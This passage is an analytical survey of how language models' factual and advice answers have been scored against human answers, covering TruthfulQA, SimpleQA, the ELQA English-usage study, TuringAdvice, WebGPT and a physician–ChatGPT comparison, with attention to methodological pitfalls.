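Unlike the tests so far, *GPT-3 vs Water Cooler Trivia participants* (Waldoch, 2021) compares GPT-3's score with a human score. Collin Waldoch, a co-founder of a company that sends weekly quizzes to teams of office workers, had millions of graded answers from players to use for the comparison. Waldoch tested GPT-3 on 156 of the company's questions, using OpenAI's stock question-answering prompt. GPT-3 got 73% right, and the players averaged 52%.

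At least 500 players had answered each question. They could have looked up the answers, but Waldoch says cheating is extremely rare, so both the players and GPT-3 were mostly working from memory. With 156 questions, chance could move GPT-3's score by about 7 points either way, much less than its 21-point lead. Waldoch also reports that 37% of players scored above 73% on their most recent quiz, but those quizzes had different questions, so the figure doesn't show how many players would have beaten GPT-3.

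GPT-3 correctly answered 52% of the questions that at most a quarter of players could answer, and 91% of those that more than three-quarters could answer. It failed all three questions that asked for a pair of rhyming words. When asked for a five-letter action ("yield"), it gave two words totalling eight letters. A person who knows the obscure answers usually knows the easy ones too, but that wasn't a safe assumption with GPT-3.

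### TruthfulQA: questions that invite false answers

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, whereas quiz questions mostly test whether it has learned a fact. Lin and colleagues reasoned that a model trained to predict human text will also learn common misconceptions, and they call the resulting errors imitative falsehoods. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis, but the reference answer is that nothing in particular happens.

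The researchers wrote questions that they expected some people to answer falsely. They had the full-size GPT-3 answer each one several times and threw out those it consistently got right, which left 437 "filtered" questions. After learning what tended to fool the model, they wrote another 380 without testing them on it. The 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law, finance and conspiracy theories.

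Each question has several true and several false reference answers, along with a source such as a Wikipedia article. The researchers judged the models' answers themselves, without knowing which model or prompt had produced them. They gave each answer one of 13 labels with fixed scores, such as 0.9 for "mostly true" and 0.1 for "mixed true/false", and counted it as true if it scored at least 0.5. About 80% of the answers closely matched a reference answer, which made the judging easier.

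An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" always counts as true. A model that gave this reply to all 817 questions would score 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore also recorded whether answers were informative. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| | True | True and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, stock trivia prompt | 20.4% | 18.2% | 79.4% |
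| GPT-3, blog-post prompt | 35.7% | 24.0% | 62.9% |
| GPT-3, "helpful" prompt | 58.1% | 21.4% | 41.9% |
| One person | 94% | 87% | 6% |

The "helpful" prompt, which told the model to decline unless it was completely certain, nearly tripled the share of true answers. The share that were both true and informative rose by only about 3 points, so the prompt mainly replaced false answers with no answer. That helps users, since no advice is better than bad medical advice, but it doesn't mean that GPT-3 could correctly answer many more of the questions. A prompt that presented the answer as part of a blog post did slightly better, with 24.0% of answers both true and informative.

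The human figures come from one participant, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. They show that the questions are answerable, but they don't allow a fair comparison of a person's knowledge with GPT-3's, because GPT-3 had no web access. Some of the participant's false answers (6% of the total) may reflect disagreement with the answer key. A second outsider, asked to pick the true answer from pairs of reference answers, disagreed with the researchers on 7 of 100 questions, and some of those disagreements were the outsider's mistakes.

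Larger models were less truthful. The smallest GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues tested gave 37.0% true answers, compared with 20.4% for the largest. This is partly because small models often give answers that are true but uninformative. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The share of answers that were both true and informative was a little higher for the largest model, at 18.2% against 14.2%.

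### Why a prompt with examples counted as zero-shot

The stock prompt contains six question-answer pairs, so by the usual definition it is a few-shot prompt. But Lin and colleagues describe their results as zero-shot because none of the examples came from TruthfulQA. The trivia questions show the model how to format an answer, but not that the coming questions are built around misconceptions.

The TruthfulQA paper warned that giving a model examples from the test itself would probably overstate its truthfulness on real tasks. A likely reason is that after seeing a few questions where the popular answer is false, a model can score better by avoiding popular answers, which won't help a user who asks an ordinary question.

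Results for Gopher fit this concern. On a multiple-choice version of the test, *Scaling Language Models* reports 29.5% accuracy without examples and 43.7% with ten answered TruthfulQA questions in the prompt. Random guessing would score 22.6%. Ten examples can't have taught Gopher the facts behind hundreds of other questions, so they must have changed how it chose among the options. The results don't show whether the examples also made Gopher more truthful outside the test.

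### The objection that the test targeted GPT-3

The Gopher researchers also pointed out that GPT-3 was bound to do badly on questions selected because they fooled it. The objection is sound for comparisons between models, because GPT-3 was the only model whose correct answers led to questions being removed. For the same reason, the 20.4% doesn't measure how often GPT-3 told the truth in general.

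The filtering explains only part of the low score. With the stock prompt, GPT-3's average truth score (from 0 to 1) was 0.284 on the unfiltered questions (those the researchers hadn't tested on it) and 0.209 on all of them. That implies about 0.14 on the filtered questions, so GPT-3 did twice as well on the unfiltered ones but still did badly. The unfiltered questions aren't a neutral sample either, because they came from people who had practiced fooling GPT-3.

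To test whether odd phrasing caused GPT-3's failures, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question so that it no longer touched on a misconception. For example, GPT-3 said that broomsticks can be used for flying, but when the question was about mops, it said they can be used to clean floors. It did well on these control questions, so odd phrasing can't explain most of its failures. Rewording the original questions without changing their meaning made little difference. GPT-J, a similar model from another group, wasn't used to filter the questions, yet only 26.8% of its answers were true.

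TruthfulQA and the office quiz show how much a score depends on the choice of questions. The same model, with much the same prompt, scored 73% on one and 20.4% on the other.

### Factual tests in 2025 and 2026

Exact match gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score of zero, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Newer tests grade the two differently. A common one is SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI. A language model usually grades the answers. The grading instructions in *Cortex* (2026), a paper that uses SimpleQA, define three grades. An answer is correct if it matches the key without contradicting it, incorrect if it is wrong or incomplete or adds a false claim, and "not attempted" if the model declines or is too vague to make a factual claim.

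Researchers often combine the grades into an F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions the model got right and the share of attempted questions it got right. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two shares than a simple average would be. If a model attempts 60 of 100 questions and gets 48 right, the shares are 48% and 80%, and F1 is 2 × 0.48 × 0.80 / (0.48 + 0.80) = 0.60.

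In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that SimpleQA had some of the old problems with answer keys: incorrect labels, near-duplicate questions and an uneven spread of topics. They built a corrected set of 1,000 questions, which are hard by design. In September 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, an F1 of 55.6 out of 100, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Newer models have since replaced both, so the score reflects performance in late 2025, not today.

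*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) deals with ambiguous and outdated keys when choosing the questions. Its closed-book part uses questions that reflect the interests of many users. Each has a single answer that Wikipedia supports and that won't change. For instance, a question about a president must specify the year.

F1 can still reward guessing. If the imaginary model above guessed on its remaining 40 questions and got 13 right, its F1 would rise from 0.60 to 0.61, despite 27 more wrong answers. If each wrong answer instead subtracted a point, guessing would lower the model's score from 36 (48 − 12) to 22 (61 − 39). *AA-Omniscience* (2025) uses an index that penalizes wrong guesses relative to abstentions. It concludes that the leading models of November 2025 still struggled to be reliably factual and often gave confident wrong answers when they were uncertain.

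Knowing more facts and knowing when to decline are partly separate abilities. *Know2Guess* (2026) tests small open models on questions they should answer and questions they should decline. Llama-3-8B correctly answered 41% of the first group but declined only 11% of the second. Qwen2.5-3B correctly answered 28% and declined 81%. Qwen3.5-9B did best overall, correctly answering 48% and declining 92%. Qwen2.5-3B was also too cautious, declining a third of the questions it should have answered, which a count of wrong answers would not show.

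## Blind ratings of GPT-3 beside posted answers: the ELQA study

Behzad and colleagues asked people to rate GPT-3's answers to questions about English alongside answers that users had posted to the same questions. The raters didn't know which were which. The study used human ratings because an answer key helps much less with these questions than with ones whose answer is a name or a date. When a learner asks why a sentence needs "is" and not "are", a good reply is a paragraph of explanation, and two good replies may have few words in common.

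The paper first appeared in May 2022. Its GPT-3 ratings are for text-davinci-003, a model from late 2022, and come from the revised version that Behzad and colleagues published in July 2023 in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in Toronto.

### What people ask about English

The ELQA corpus has more than 70,000 questions with their posted answers, from the Stack Exchange sites English Language Learners and English Language & Usage. The latter is, by its own description, for linguists, etymologists and serious enthusiasts.

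The researchers call this material metalinguistic, meaning language about language. One of them, Nathan Schneider, later explained in *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) that this deserves its own test because most of what people know about their language is implicit. Five-year-olds can make nouns plural without knowing what a noun is. Similarly, GPT-3's good English is no evidence that it can explain English.

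On their conference poster, Behzad and colleagues sort the questions into types, based on reading a sample. About 38% are fluency questions, which ask whether a sentence is right or which of two is better. For example, one user asked whether a person "is believed to be awarded" a prize or "is believed to have been awarded" it. Another 20% or so ask how to express a given meaning, 19% ask what a given expression means, and about 11% ask for grammatical analysis. The rest cover pronunciation, word origins and other topics.

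Some of these questions are much easier to get right than others. A model can pick the better of two sentences without being able to say why it is better, but a question that asks for the grammar requires that explanation. According to *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026), the models in the ELQA study did better on questions about meaning than on explicit grammatical analysis. GPT-3's average rating would probably have been lower on a site where more people asked for grammatical analysis.

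Behzad and colleagues divided a smaller, cleaner part of the corpus into training, development and test sets. These sets contain only answers with a vote score of at least 4, so the models learned from answers that the sites' users had liked. The filter also affects what the human answers in the comparison represent.

### Five answers to each question

The researchers chose 75 questions for the human evaluation and collected five answers to each, 375 in all. Two were posted answers, one top-rated and one low-rated. The others came from GPT-3 with four examples in its prompt, GPT-3 fine-tuned on 1,000 question-answer pairs, and the largest T5 model. (The poster says the prompt had five examples, but the paper says four.)

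The raters were six native English speakers who worked or studied in natural language processing. At least two of them rated each question's answers, which appeared in random order with no sign of their source.

Raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on two criteria. Well-formedness was whether the text looked like a good answer, regardless of its content. Correctness and completeness was whether the information was a valid response to the question, regardless of style. With only one overall score, a well-written wrong answer and a clumsy right one could have received the same score.

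The blinding was probably imperfect. Anyone who works with language models may recognize their style, and a poor T5 answer would often have been easy to spot. Seeing five answers together may also have affected the scores, since a mediocre answer looks better beside a terrible one. These problems could have raised or lowered GPT-3's ratings.

### What the raters thought

| | Well-formedness | Correctness and completeness |
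|---|---|---|
| Top-rated posted answer | 4.83 | 4.49 |
| Low-rated posted answer | 4.68 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3, four examples | 4.84 | 3.70 |

GPT-3 matched the top-rated human answers on well-formedness, with a negligible difference of 0.01. All three averages were so close to the maximum of 5 that this criterion could hardly distinguish one good writer from another. On correctness, GPT-3 scored 0.79 points below the top-rated answers and 0.21 below the low-rated ones. Readers could not have detected either gap from how well the answers were written.

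The top-rated answer had an advantage because voters had chosen it from everything people posted, whereas GPT-3 gave only one answer, with no selection from a larger batch. The 0.79 gap is therefore between a single model's output and the combined result of many people's answers and votes. A fairer comparison would have used a posted answer chosen at random, which would presumably have scored between the two human averages, at least if the researchers had drawn it from the same pool.

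The averages also don't show how GPT-3 fell behind. The researchers counted how often each source came first and last on correctness across 150 sets of ratings (which fits two raters for each of 75 questions). GPT-3 and the low-rated human answer each came first or tied for first 68 times, but GPT-3 came last 30 times and the low-rated answer 20 times.

GPT-3 gave the best answer, or tied for the best, in 45% of cases, as often as the weaker human. It did worse overall because its answers were more often the worst. Someone who read only its successes would have thought it at least as good as that human.

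The counts of 30 and 20 are small, though, and an answer that two raters dislike is counted twice. A different 75 questions might well have closed the gap or doubled it, and the same is true of the 0.21 difference between GPT-3 and the low-rated answers. GPT-3's shortfall against the top-rated answers is much too large to attribute to the choice of questions.

### Why four examples beat a thousand

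GPT-3 given four examples was the best model in the study. Human raters scored it above the version fine-tuned on 1,000 pairs, even though fine-tuning usually improves a model's performance on a task. According to the poster, the automatic scores gave a different impression. T5 was far behind, averaging no more than 2.25 for correctness, but it is about one-sixteenth the size of GPT-3, so its low scores are weak evidence about fine-tuning.

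The most likely reason is that the two versions of GPT-3 started from different models. The prompt with four examples went to text-davinci-003, which had extra training on human feedback. At the time, OpenAI let customers fine-tune only its base models, so the fine-tuned version almost certainly started from the original davinci. It was trained on a thousand forum answers but had none of OpenAI's later training.

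Later training of this kind can matter a great deal for questions about language. Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026), in *The LALA Benchmark*, gave 17 models a set of expert-written questions about language and literature. Human experts gave the base version of DeepSeek V3 2.7% of the available marks and the version with further training 40.5%. The comparison exaggerates the difference in knowledge, because the prompts had no worked examples to prompt the base model to answer. A thousand training pairs would have fixed that problem for davinci, but they are less likely to have replaced everything else that text-davinci-003 had gained from OpenAI's contractors and reward model.

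A model can't learn the grammar behind all the other questions from a thousand forum answers, any more than from four. It can learn how people on the site write, including their confident tone and their habit of naming a rule. A model that names rules more often without knowing more of them may state more false ones. Behzad and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would fit a model that writes like the site's users and is wrong more often than they are.

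Fine-tuning can still work better than prompting on a narrower task. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026) describes small fine-tuned models that outperform much larger prompted ones at finding phrases in a transcript of a learner's speech that involve one of 34 grammar concepts, labeling each use as correct or incorrect, and explaining any mistakes. The list of concepts is fixed, unlike the range of questions on a public site, so the training examples can cover most of what the models will be given later.

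### "All that glitters is not gold"

One of the 75 questions received a fluent but wrong answer. A learner thought "glitters" was plural in the proverb "All that glitters is not gold" and asked why the next word was "is" and not "are".

The learner had mixed up nouns and verbs. An -s makes most English nouns plural, but a present-tense verb takes an -s when its subject is singular ("it glitters", but "they glitter"). The subject of the proverb is "all that glitters", where "all" means "everything" and takes a singular verb, as in "all is well". "Glitters" and "is" are therefore both singular, as the usual rule requires.

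GPT-3 began well by explaining that things which seem valuable may not be. It then said that the proverb is in the "historic present", which people use in stories to describe past events as if they were happening now, as in "so last night this man walks up to me". But the proverb states a general truth, for which English uses the ordinary present tense.

GPT-3's answer continued with the claims that "glitters" is "indeed plural" and that "is" gives the phrase immediacy and timelessness. The raters gave this answer 5 out of 5 for well-formedness and 2 out of 5 for correctness.

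A careful reader could reject the explanation without knowing what the historic present is. "Are" is also in the present tense, so tense can't explain why the proverb has "is" rather than "are". The title of the learner's question may have misled GPT-3, because in it he asked for an explanation of the "verb tense". The rest of the question shows that he was asking about singular and plural. A teacher would have noticed that he was using the wrong word and answered the question he meant.

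GPT-3's answer was worse for this learner than no answer, because it confirmed his false belief about the -s on verbs. If he applied that belief elsewhere, he would write "they glitters". He also couldn't have detected the error from the answer itself, which has a technical term, a definition and a conclusion where a correct answer would have them.

### Whether GPT-3 had seen the questions before

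GPT-3 might have produced some of its good answers by partly reproducing Stack Exchange posts from its training data. To check this, Behzad and colleagues compared the correctness ratings of its answers to recent questions, which were less likely to be in that data, with those of its answers to older ones. The average rating was 3.83 for the recent questions and 3.61 for the older ones.

If GPT-3 had relied heavily on memorized posts, it should have done worse on the recent questions. It did slightly better, which is decent evidence against the simplest form of the concern, that it was mostly repeating those posts.

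The comparison between recent and older questions can't rule out a smaller effect. If the two groups together make up the 75 questions, then about 30 were recent, because with that split 3.83 and 3.61 average to 3.70. With groups that small, a few easy questions among the recent ones could hide a real advantage on the older ones. The researchers had no way to make the two groups equally difficult.

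A recent question can repeat an older one in different words. Learners ask about the same prepositions and verb forms year after year, and many web pages answer them, so GPT-3's training data may already have included many explanations of the point a new question raises. Whether that counts as contamination depends on the purpose of the study. A learner has no reason to care where a correct explanation came from, but a researcher testing whether the model can analyze unfamiliar sentences would need ones that nobody has discussed, since a recent posting date doesn't rule out earlier discussion.

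Exposure didn't guarantee a good answer either. GPT-3 got "All that glitters is not gold" wrong, even though people have been explaining the saying for centuries.

### What a low-rated answer was

The comparison with low-rated human answers is hard to interpret because the paper leaves unclear how low their ratings were. It describes them as the answers that site users preferred least, but the training, development and test sets contain only answers with a vote score of 4 or more, while scores in the smaller corpus as a whole go down to −13. If the 75 questions came with answers from the filtered sets, each "low-rated" answer was only the least popular of several that users had liked. If not, users may have voted down some of the low-rated answers.

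In the first case, GPT-3 came close to answers that had already passed a quality filter, so it might have beaten an ordinary posted answer, since many of those never reach a score of 4. In the second case, GPT-3 was on average slightly less accurate than answers the site's users had rejected, which would be a much poorer result.

The ratings support the first reading. An average of 3.91 out of 5 for correctness, with 68 first places or ties, is surprisingly good for answers that users had rejected. This evidence isn't conclusive, because users also vote answers down for being rude, short or late. Looking up the vote scores of the answers in the released evaluation data would settle the matter.

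### Who the raters were

The raters knew about language technology, and some had probably studied linguistics, but Behzad and colleagues did not recruit them as specialists in English grammar. This hardly matters for many of the questions, since any native speaker can tell that "I can't access for Gmail" is wrong.

The raters' lack of training in grammar matters more for explanations. A native speaker knows that "all that glitters is" sounds right, but may not be sure whether "historic present" is the proper name for its tense. The raters did mark down the answer that used that term, but they may have missed other plausible inventions, particularly about word origins, where a native speaker's intuition doesn't help. They may also have marked down a correct posted answer because it used unfamiliar terms. The first kind of mistake would have raised GPT-3's ratings and the second would have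 lowered those of the human answers, so grammarians would more likely have widened the gap than narrowed it.

Two raters per question are also too few to show which answers were hard to judge. If one gives a 5 and the other a 2, the average of 3.5 looks like mild approval from both.

### Two conclusions that seem to disagree

Behzad and colleagues concluded on their poster that many of GPT-3's answers "would likely have received high user ratings if submitted" to the site. But they also concluded that the model had not reached the point "where we would want to trust its answers without human review".

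The two conclusions are compatible because the first is about many of the answers and the second is about relying on any answer GPT-3 gives. The 68 first places and ties support the first conclusion. The 30 last places support the second, because a learner who asks one question doesn't know which group her answer will fall into.

A question site also provides the kind of review recommended in the second conclusion. If GPT-3's answer about the proverb had been posted on English Language Learners, someone would probably have commented that "glitters" is singular, and others could have voted the answer down or posted a better one. A high score there would have come from people who had read the answer and could object. A learner who asks GPT-3 the same question directly gets the same text without the comments, votes or rival answers.

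The first conclusion is a conjecture, though, because the researchers never posted any of the answers. They had good reason not to, since a fair test would have meant presenting a model's text as a person's to learners who might have believed it.

The ratings give the conjecture some indirect support. The top-rated posted answers got higher correctness ratings than the low-rated ones (4.49 against 3.91), so the raters and the site's voters agreed to some extent on what makes a good answer. If the raters liked an answer from GPT-3, there was then a fair chance that the voters would have liked it too.

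The support for this conjecture is weaker than it may seem. An average gap of 0.58 between two groups of answers isn't enough to predict a single answer's score, and votes depend on things the raters never saw, such as how many people visit the page. GPT-3's average correctness was also below that of the low-rated answers, so the conjecture can only apply to its better answers. The researchers also didn't say what score they would call high. Matching the low-rated answers would be a fairly good result on the site if those answers had scores of 4 or more, but an unimpressive one if some had negative scores.

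Later summaries of the study tend to report only one of its two conclusions. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* reports that the models' answers were fluent but less correct than human ones, and often partly wrong or misleading. That is accurate for the averages, but it omits that GPT-3's answer was the best, or tied for the best, nearly half the time. Schneider and Anastasopoulos describe the results more favorably, saying that GPT-3 answered many questions accurately but in some cases fell short of the highest-rated user answer.

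### Newer models and questions about English

No newer model appears to have gone through the same evaluation. Schneider and Anastasopoulos noted in April 2026 that nobody had yet evaluated then-current state-of-the-art models on ELQA. So 3.70 remains the best result by the study's own measure, although the model that produced it is several generations old.

The closest follow-up to the ELQA study, *To Ask LLMs about English Grammaticality, Prompt Them in a Different Language* (Behzad, Zeldes and Schneider, 2024), uses a much simpler test modeled on ELQA's fluency questions. Models see two versions of a learner's sentence, one of them with a single error, and must choose the more grammatical and native-like one. GPT-4 chose correctly for 67.6% of 250 English pairs, where guessing would get 50%. When the question was in Ukrainian and the sentences were still in English, it scored 79.6%.

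GPT-4 needed the same knowledge both times, so the 67.6% can't measure how much English grammar it had learned. The researchers suspect that heavy training on other tasks in English made the model less likely to treat an English prompt as a question about language. Whatever the cause, a learner who asked in English would have got worse advice than the model could give.

When the model chose the wrong sentence, they also asked it to explain its choice. In more than 60% of the cases they reviewed, it changed to the right sentence. In some of the others, both sentences were acceptable, with slightly different meanings, so the answer key was too strict. They asked only about wrong choices, so the study doesn't show whether the same question would also have made the model abandon right ones. A learner would need to know that before using this method, because they can't tell which choices are wrong.

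Tests from 2026 come closer to ELQA's task, which was to give an explanation. In *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind*, Šekrst and Kovačić (2026) had human experts judge how well several models identify, correct and explain common learners' mistakes. The models were impressive at correcting mistakes, but their explanations often lacked the terminology and specialist knowledge that language teaching requires. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* uses a language model to judge the explanations. The judge rejects any explanation that states an incorrect rule, which would have ruled out GPT-3's account of "glitters", but it accepts sound explanations even if they are weak as teaching.

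The hardest of these tests is the LALA benchmark of October 2026. Linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote its 236 questions, each with an ideal answer, and six of these scholars scored the models' responses from 0 to 2. Claude Fable 5 earned 72.3% of the available marks, Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 59.9%. A partly correct answer earns half marks, so these percentages are not shares of questions answered correctly. They also can't be compared with GPT-3's 3.70 out of 5, because Foster and colleagues made many of the LALA questions deliberately confusing and expected an expert's answer.

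One group of LALA questions, like the learner's question about "glitters", contains a misleading premise or altered wording that the model has to notice. One asks how a speech from *Othello* shows the hero's jealous suspicions, although he makes the speech before he has any. Human graders gave all 17 models an average score of 25.4% on this group, the lowest of any category. GPT-5.6 Sol graded a second set of answers to the same questions and gave them 85.1% for relevance, 44.8% for accuracy and 22.4% for covering the ideal answer's content.

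## Choosing between a model's answer and the top-voted one

The ELQA raters scored every answer on a scale. In a preference comparison, judges instead choose between a model's answer and a person's. Researchers often use the answer with the highest vote score on the site as the human one.

### Parity with a particular answer

Researchers who report a preference rate have to decide how to count ties. Suppose judges prefer the model's answer 90 times, prefer the person's answer 70 times and call 40 ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives the model (90 + 20) / 200 = 55%. Counting only outright wins gives it 90 / 200 = 45%, so the same judgments can put the model above or below 50%.

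If judges prefer the model's answers to the reference answers 50% of the time, the two sets are level, but both could be poor. A model that beats careless one-line replies 90% of the time might still lose to careful explanations nearly every time. A preference rate therefore means little unless the reader knows where the reference answers came from and how much effort went into them.

### Advice on real problems

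In *TuringAdvice*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) tested whether models could help people with real problems. They collected 200 popular Reddit posts asking for advice on matters such as relationships, computer trouble and the law. The posts dated from 28 October to 7 November 2020, too recent for any of the models to have seen them in training.

For each request, three workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk compared a model's advice with the highest-scoring advice on Reddit. The workers didn't know which was which, and the majority decided the winner.

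| Source of the advice | Preferred to the top Reddit advice |
|---|---|
| Stock sentences picked by topic | 2.5% |
| Top advice copied from the most similar older post | 4.0% |
| GPT-3, no examples | 4.0% |
| Grover, a smaller model, fine-tuned | 4.5% |
| T5, fine-tuned | 14.5% |
| Second-highest-scoring Reddit advice | 41% |

The second-highest-scoring advice, also written by people, won only 41% of the time against the top-scoring advice. A score of 50% in this test therefore means matching the advice voters liked best, which is probably well above the level of an ordinary human reply. The models also scored far below 41%, so the difficulty of the comparison alone doesn't explain their low scores.

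Majority voting lowers a weak system's score. If each worker independently prefers the model's advice with probability p, at least two of the three will prefer it with probability 3p² − 2p³. A p of 12% gives about 4%, GPT-3's score, and a p of 24% gives about 14.5%, T5's. Real workers agree more than this assumes, because some advice is obviously bad, so the true effect was probably smaller. Still, GPT-3's 4.0% is not directly comparable with a rate from a study that counts every judgment separately. Zellers and colleagues suspected that using five or seven workers per request would have lowered every model's score.

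### Whether the model or the prompt failed

GPT-3 got no worked examples in this test. The requests could run to more than a thousand words, so GPT-3's context window barely had room for one. OpenAI also hadn't released the model for fine-tuning, whereas T5 had trained on 600,000 pieces of Reddit advice.

Zellers and colleagues made the prompt look like a page quoting Reddit, with a realistic link, the request, and a line introducing a comment by "Chuckflowers22" with 533 points. They found this user, who had won a monthly award for fashion advice, by searching the web for Reddit's best advice giver.

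GPT-3 sometimes continued the page too literally, adding the text of website buttons such as "Submit Reply Delete". It also often gave blank answers. The researchers used software to remove much of the stray text and reran GPT-3 when an answer was blank.

Examples in the prompt tend to fix failures like these, so the 4.0% probably understates how well the base model could have performed with a context window long enough to include examples. They seem less likely to have fixed its other mistakes. In one case, a manager in New Jersey wrote that staff couldn't eat indoors because of Covid, couldn't leave the property, and had only a cold tent to eat in. The top Reddit advice explained that the state doesn't require meal breaks for adults and suggested asking for heaters. GPT-3 contradicted itself and made up a restaurant in the building.

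The result is decent evidence that GPT-3 would have given an ordinary user bad advice in 2020. It is much weaker evidence that T5 understood people's problems better than GPT-3 did, because only T5 was trained on the task.

### Dangerous advice, and why nobody posted it

After choosing a winner, the workers rated the losing advice. They judged about 10% of GPT-3's advice dangerous, a category that included racist and sexist text, compared with 3% of T5's. They thought 33% of GPT-3's advice would never help anyone.

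The researchers had removed requests about suicide, assault and abuse, so the 10% comes from comparatively mild problems. The workers rated only the losing advice, so the study didn't record whether any winning advice was dangerous. This omission hardly matters for a model that wins 4% of the time, but it would matter a great deal for one that wins most of its comparisons.

Zellers and colleagues thought that, in a sense, the ideal test would be to post a model's advice on Reddit and count the votes. They decided against it because someone with a real problem might mistake the machine's advice for a person's and be harmed by following it. Paid workers were safer judges, but they had no stake in the outcome and couldn't report whether the advice had worked.

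### WebGPT against Reddit and against paid writers

A year later, OpenAI reported that judges preferred answers from WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the web, to the top-voted human ones. OpenAI fine-tuned WebGPT rather than relying on a few-shot prompt. The training data included about 6,000 demonstrations by contractors, who answered questions with the same text-based browser. The best version wrote 64 answers to each new question, and a reward model picked the one it scored highest. Judges preferred this version to the one without the selection step 68% of the time.

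Most of the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a section of Reddit where people ask for simple explanations. Judges preferred WebGPT's answer to the top-voted Reddit answer in 69% of comparisons, and to a contractor's answer in 56%, with each tie counted as half a win.

These two figures give a rough idea of how the contractors' answers compare with the top-voted Reddit answers. A rate of 69% is odds of 69 to 31, or about 2.2 to 1, and 56% is odds of about 1.3 to 1. If preferences combine as the reward model assumes, dividing the first odds by the second gives the odds of a contractor's answer beating a Reddit answer, about 1.75 to 1, or 64%. Nobody measured this directly, and different people judged the two comparisons under different instructions, but it suggests that the top-voted answer was easier to beat than the contractor's.

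The researchers behind *WebGPT* also trusted the Reddit comparison less, and gave four reasons.

Judges had a harder time checking facts in this comparison than in the other, where both answers came with references and judges had detailed instructions for checking whether those references supported each claim. Reddit answers seldom cite sources, so the researchers removed WebGPT's references to hide which answer was which. Judges could use a search engine, but checking a technical claim often takes expertise.

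The criteria were also vague. The judges in the Reddit comparison were new contractors with only brief instructions. They had to decide which answer was more accurate, which was easier to follow and which would help the asker more. The researchers did this on purpose, because ordinary users don't follow a rating manual. But it makes it hard to know why the judges preferred one answer overall.

Removing the references didn't fully hide which answers came from WebGPT, because it still wrote in a different style from Reddit users. Some Reddit answers also contained links that the judges were told not to open, so a person who answered mainly by linking to a good page would have got little credit for it.

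Finally, people who ask questions on ELI5 want an original, simple explanation, which wasn't one of the criteria. Many questions also get only a few low-effort answers. This seems the most serious of the four problems, because it lowers the quality of the reference answers. When a question gets little attention, its top-voted answer may be the only one anybody wrote.

The comparison with contractors is better than the one with top-voted answers, but it still favors the model. The reward model was trained on the preferences of judges who followed the same procedure as the judges in this test, so it selected the kind of answer they prefer. It also chose from 64 answers, whereas the contractor wrote only one, in about 15 minutes. OpenAI's own summary of the project reports the 56% preference over contractors' answers and leaves out the 69% preference over top-voted ones, which seems the right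 choice.

### The earlier result of 23%

*Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) reported a much lower rate on ELI5 questions. The system found Wikipedia passages and used them to write a paragraph. Judges preferred its answer 14% of the time and the human answer 68% of the time, and called the other 18% ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives 14 + 9 = 23%, the figure the WebGPT researchers compared with their own 69%.

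The two rates come from comparisons with different human answers. Krishna and colleagues used the longest Reddit answer to each question, while OpenAI used the top-voted one. The judges also differed. Krishna and colleagues relied on 20 volunteers, mostly computer science graduate students. These differences can't easily explain a jump from 23% to 69%, so WebGPT, which also had vastly more computing power behind it, was almost certainly better. But the 46-point gap doesn't measure how much better it was.

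Krishna and colleagues mainly wanted to show that the usual way of testing on ELI5 didn't work. The public leaderboard ranked systems partly by ROUGE-L, a relative of ROUGE-1 that also takes word order into account. The system that lost so badly to the human answers ranked first on that leaderboard, with a ROUGE-L score of 24.4. The longest human answers scored only 21.2 when compared with the other human answers. Copying the question five times scored 20.0, higher than two earlier systems that searched for documents.

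They also gave their system random Wikipedia passages instead of relevant ones. Judges preferred the answers written with relevant passages only slightly more often, 40% of the time compared with 33% for random passages. The system evidently wasn't using the passages it retrieved. It may not have needed to, because at least 81% of the test questions they checked had a paraphrase in the training data.

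The leaderboard scores showed none of this. The best argument for asking people to choose between two answers is that their choices immediately showed how far the system's answers were from a good human one.

### Physicians' replies on Reddit

The best-known comparison of this kind, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023), uses physicians' answers as the reference, regardless of their vote scores. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues took 195 medical questions from Reddit that a verified physician had answered and put them to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three health professionals judged each pair of answers. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of the 585 judgments and rated 78.5% of its answers good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians'.

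ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52. The preference for ChatGPT fell to 71.4% when Ayers and colleagues counted only the longer half of the physicians' replies, and to 62.0% when they counted only the longest quarter. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses*, the computer scientist James Davenport concluded that ChatGPT might not be preferred if the replies were equally long.

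The study can't settle that point. The longest quarter of the physicians' replies starts at 62 words, so most replies in that quarter were probably still much shorter than ChatGPT's. Physicians who write more may also give better advice, so part of the drop could reflect quality.

Davenport also doubted the blinding, since length and style "surely made it obvious in practice" which reply was which. Maria Liakata, who works on language processing, objected that "which response is better" is a vague question. A published example about a head injury supports her. The three judges gave the physician's reply a higher average for quality (4.67 out of 5, against 4.33), yet all preferred ChatGPT's, probably because of its manner, since it had scored much higher for empathy. In another example, about a swallowed toothpick, Davenport thought the physician's reply was more accurate, but all three judges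 again chose ChatGPT's.

Ayers and colleagues acknowledged that the judges were coauthors of the study and that nobody had separately checked the replies for accuracy or invented information. Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi (2023) added in a letter, *Machine-Made Empathy?*, that the physicians were writing in the style of a social network. They thought telling ChatGPT to answer like a Reddit user would have made the comparison fairer.

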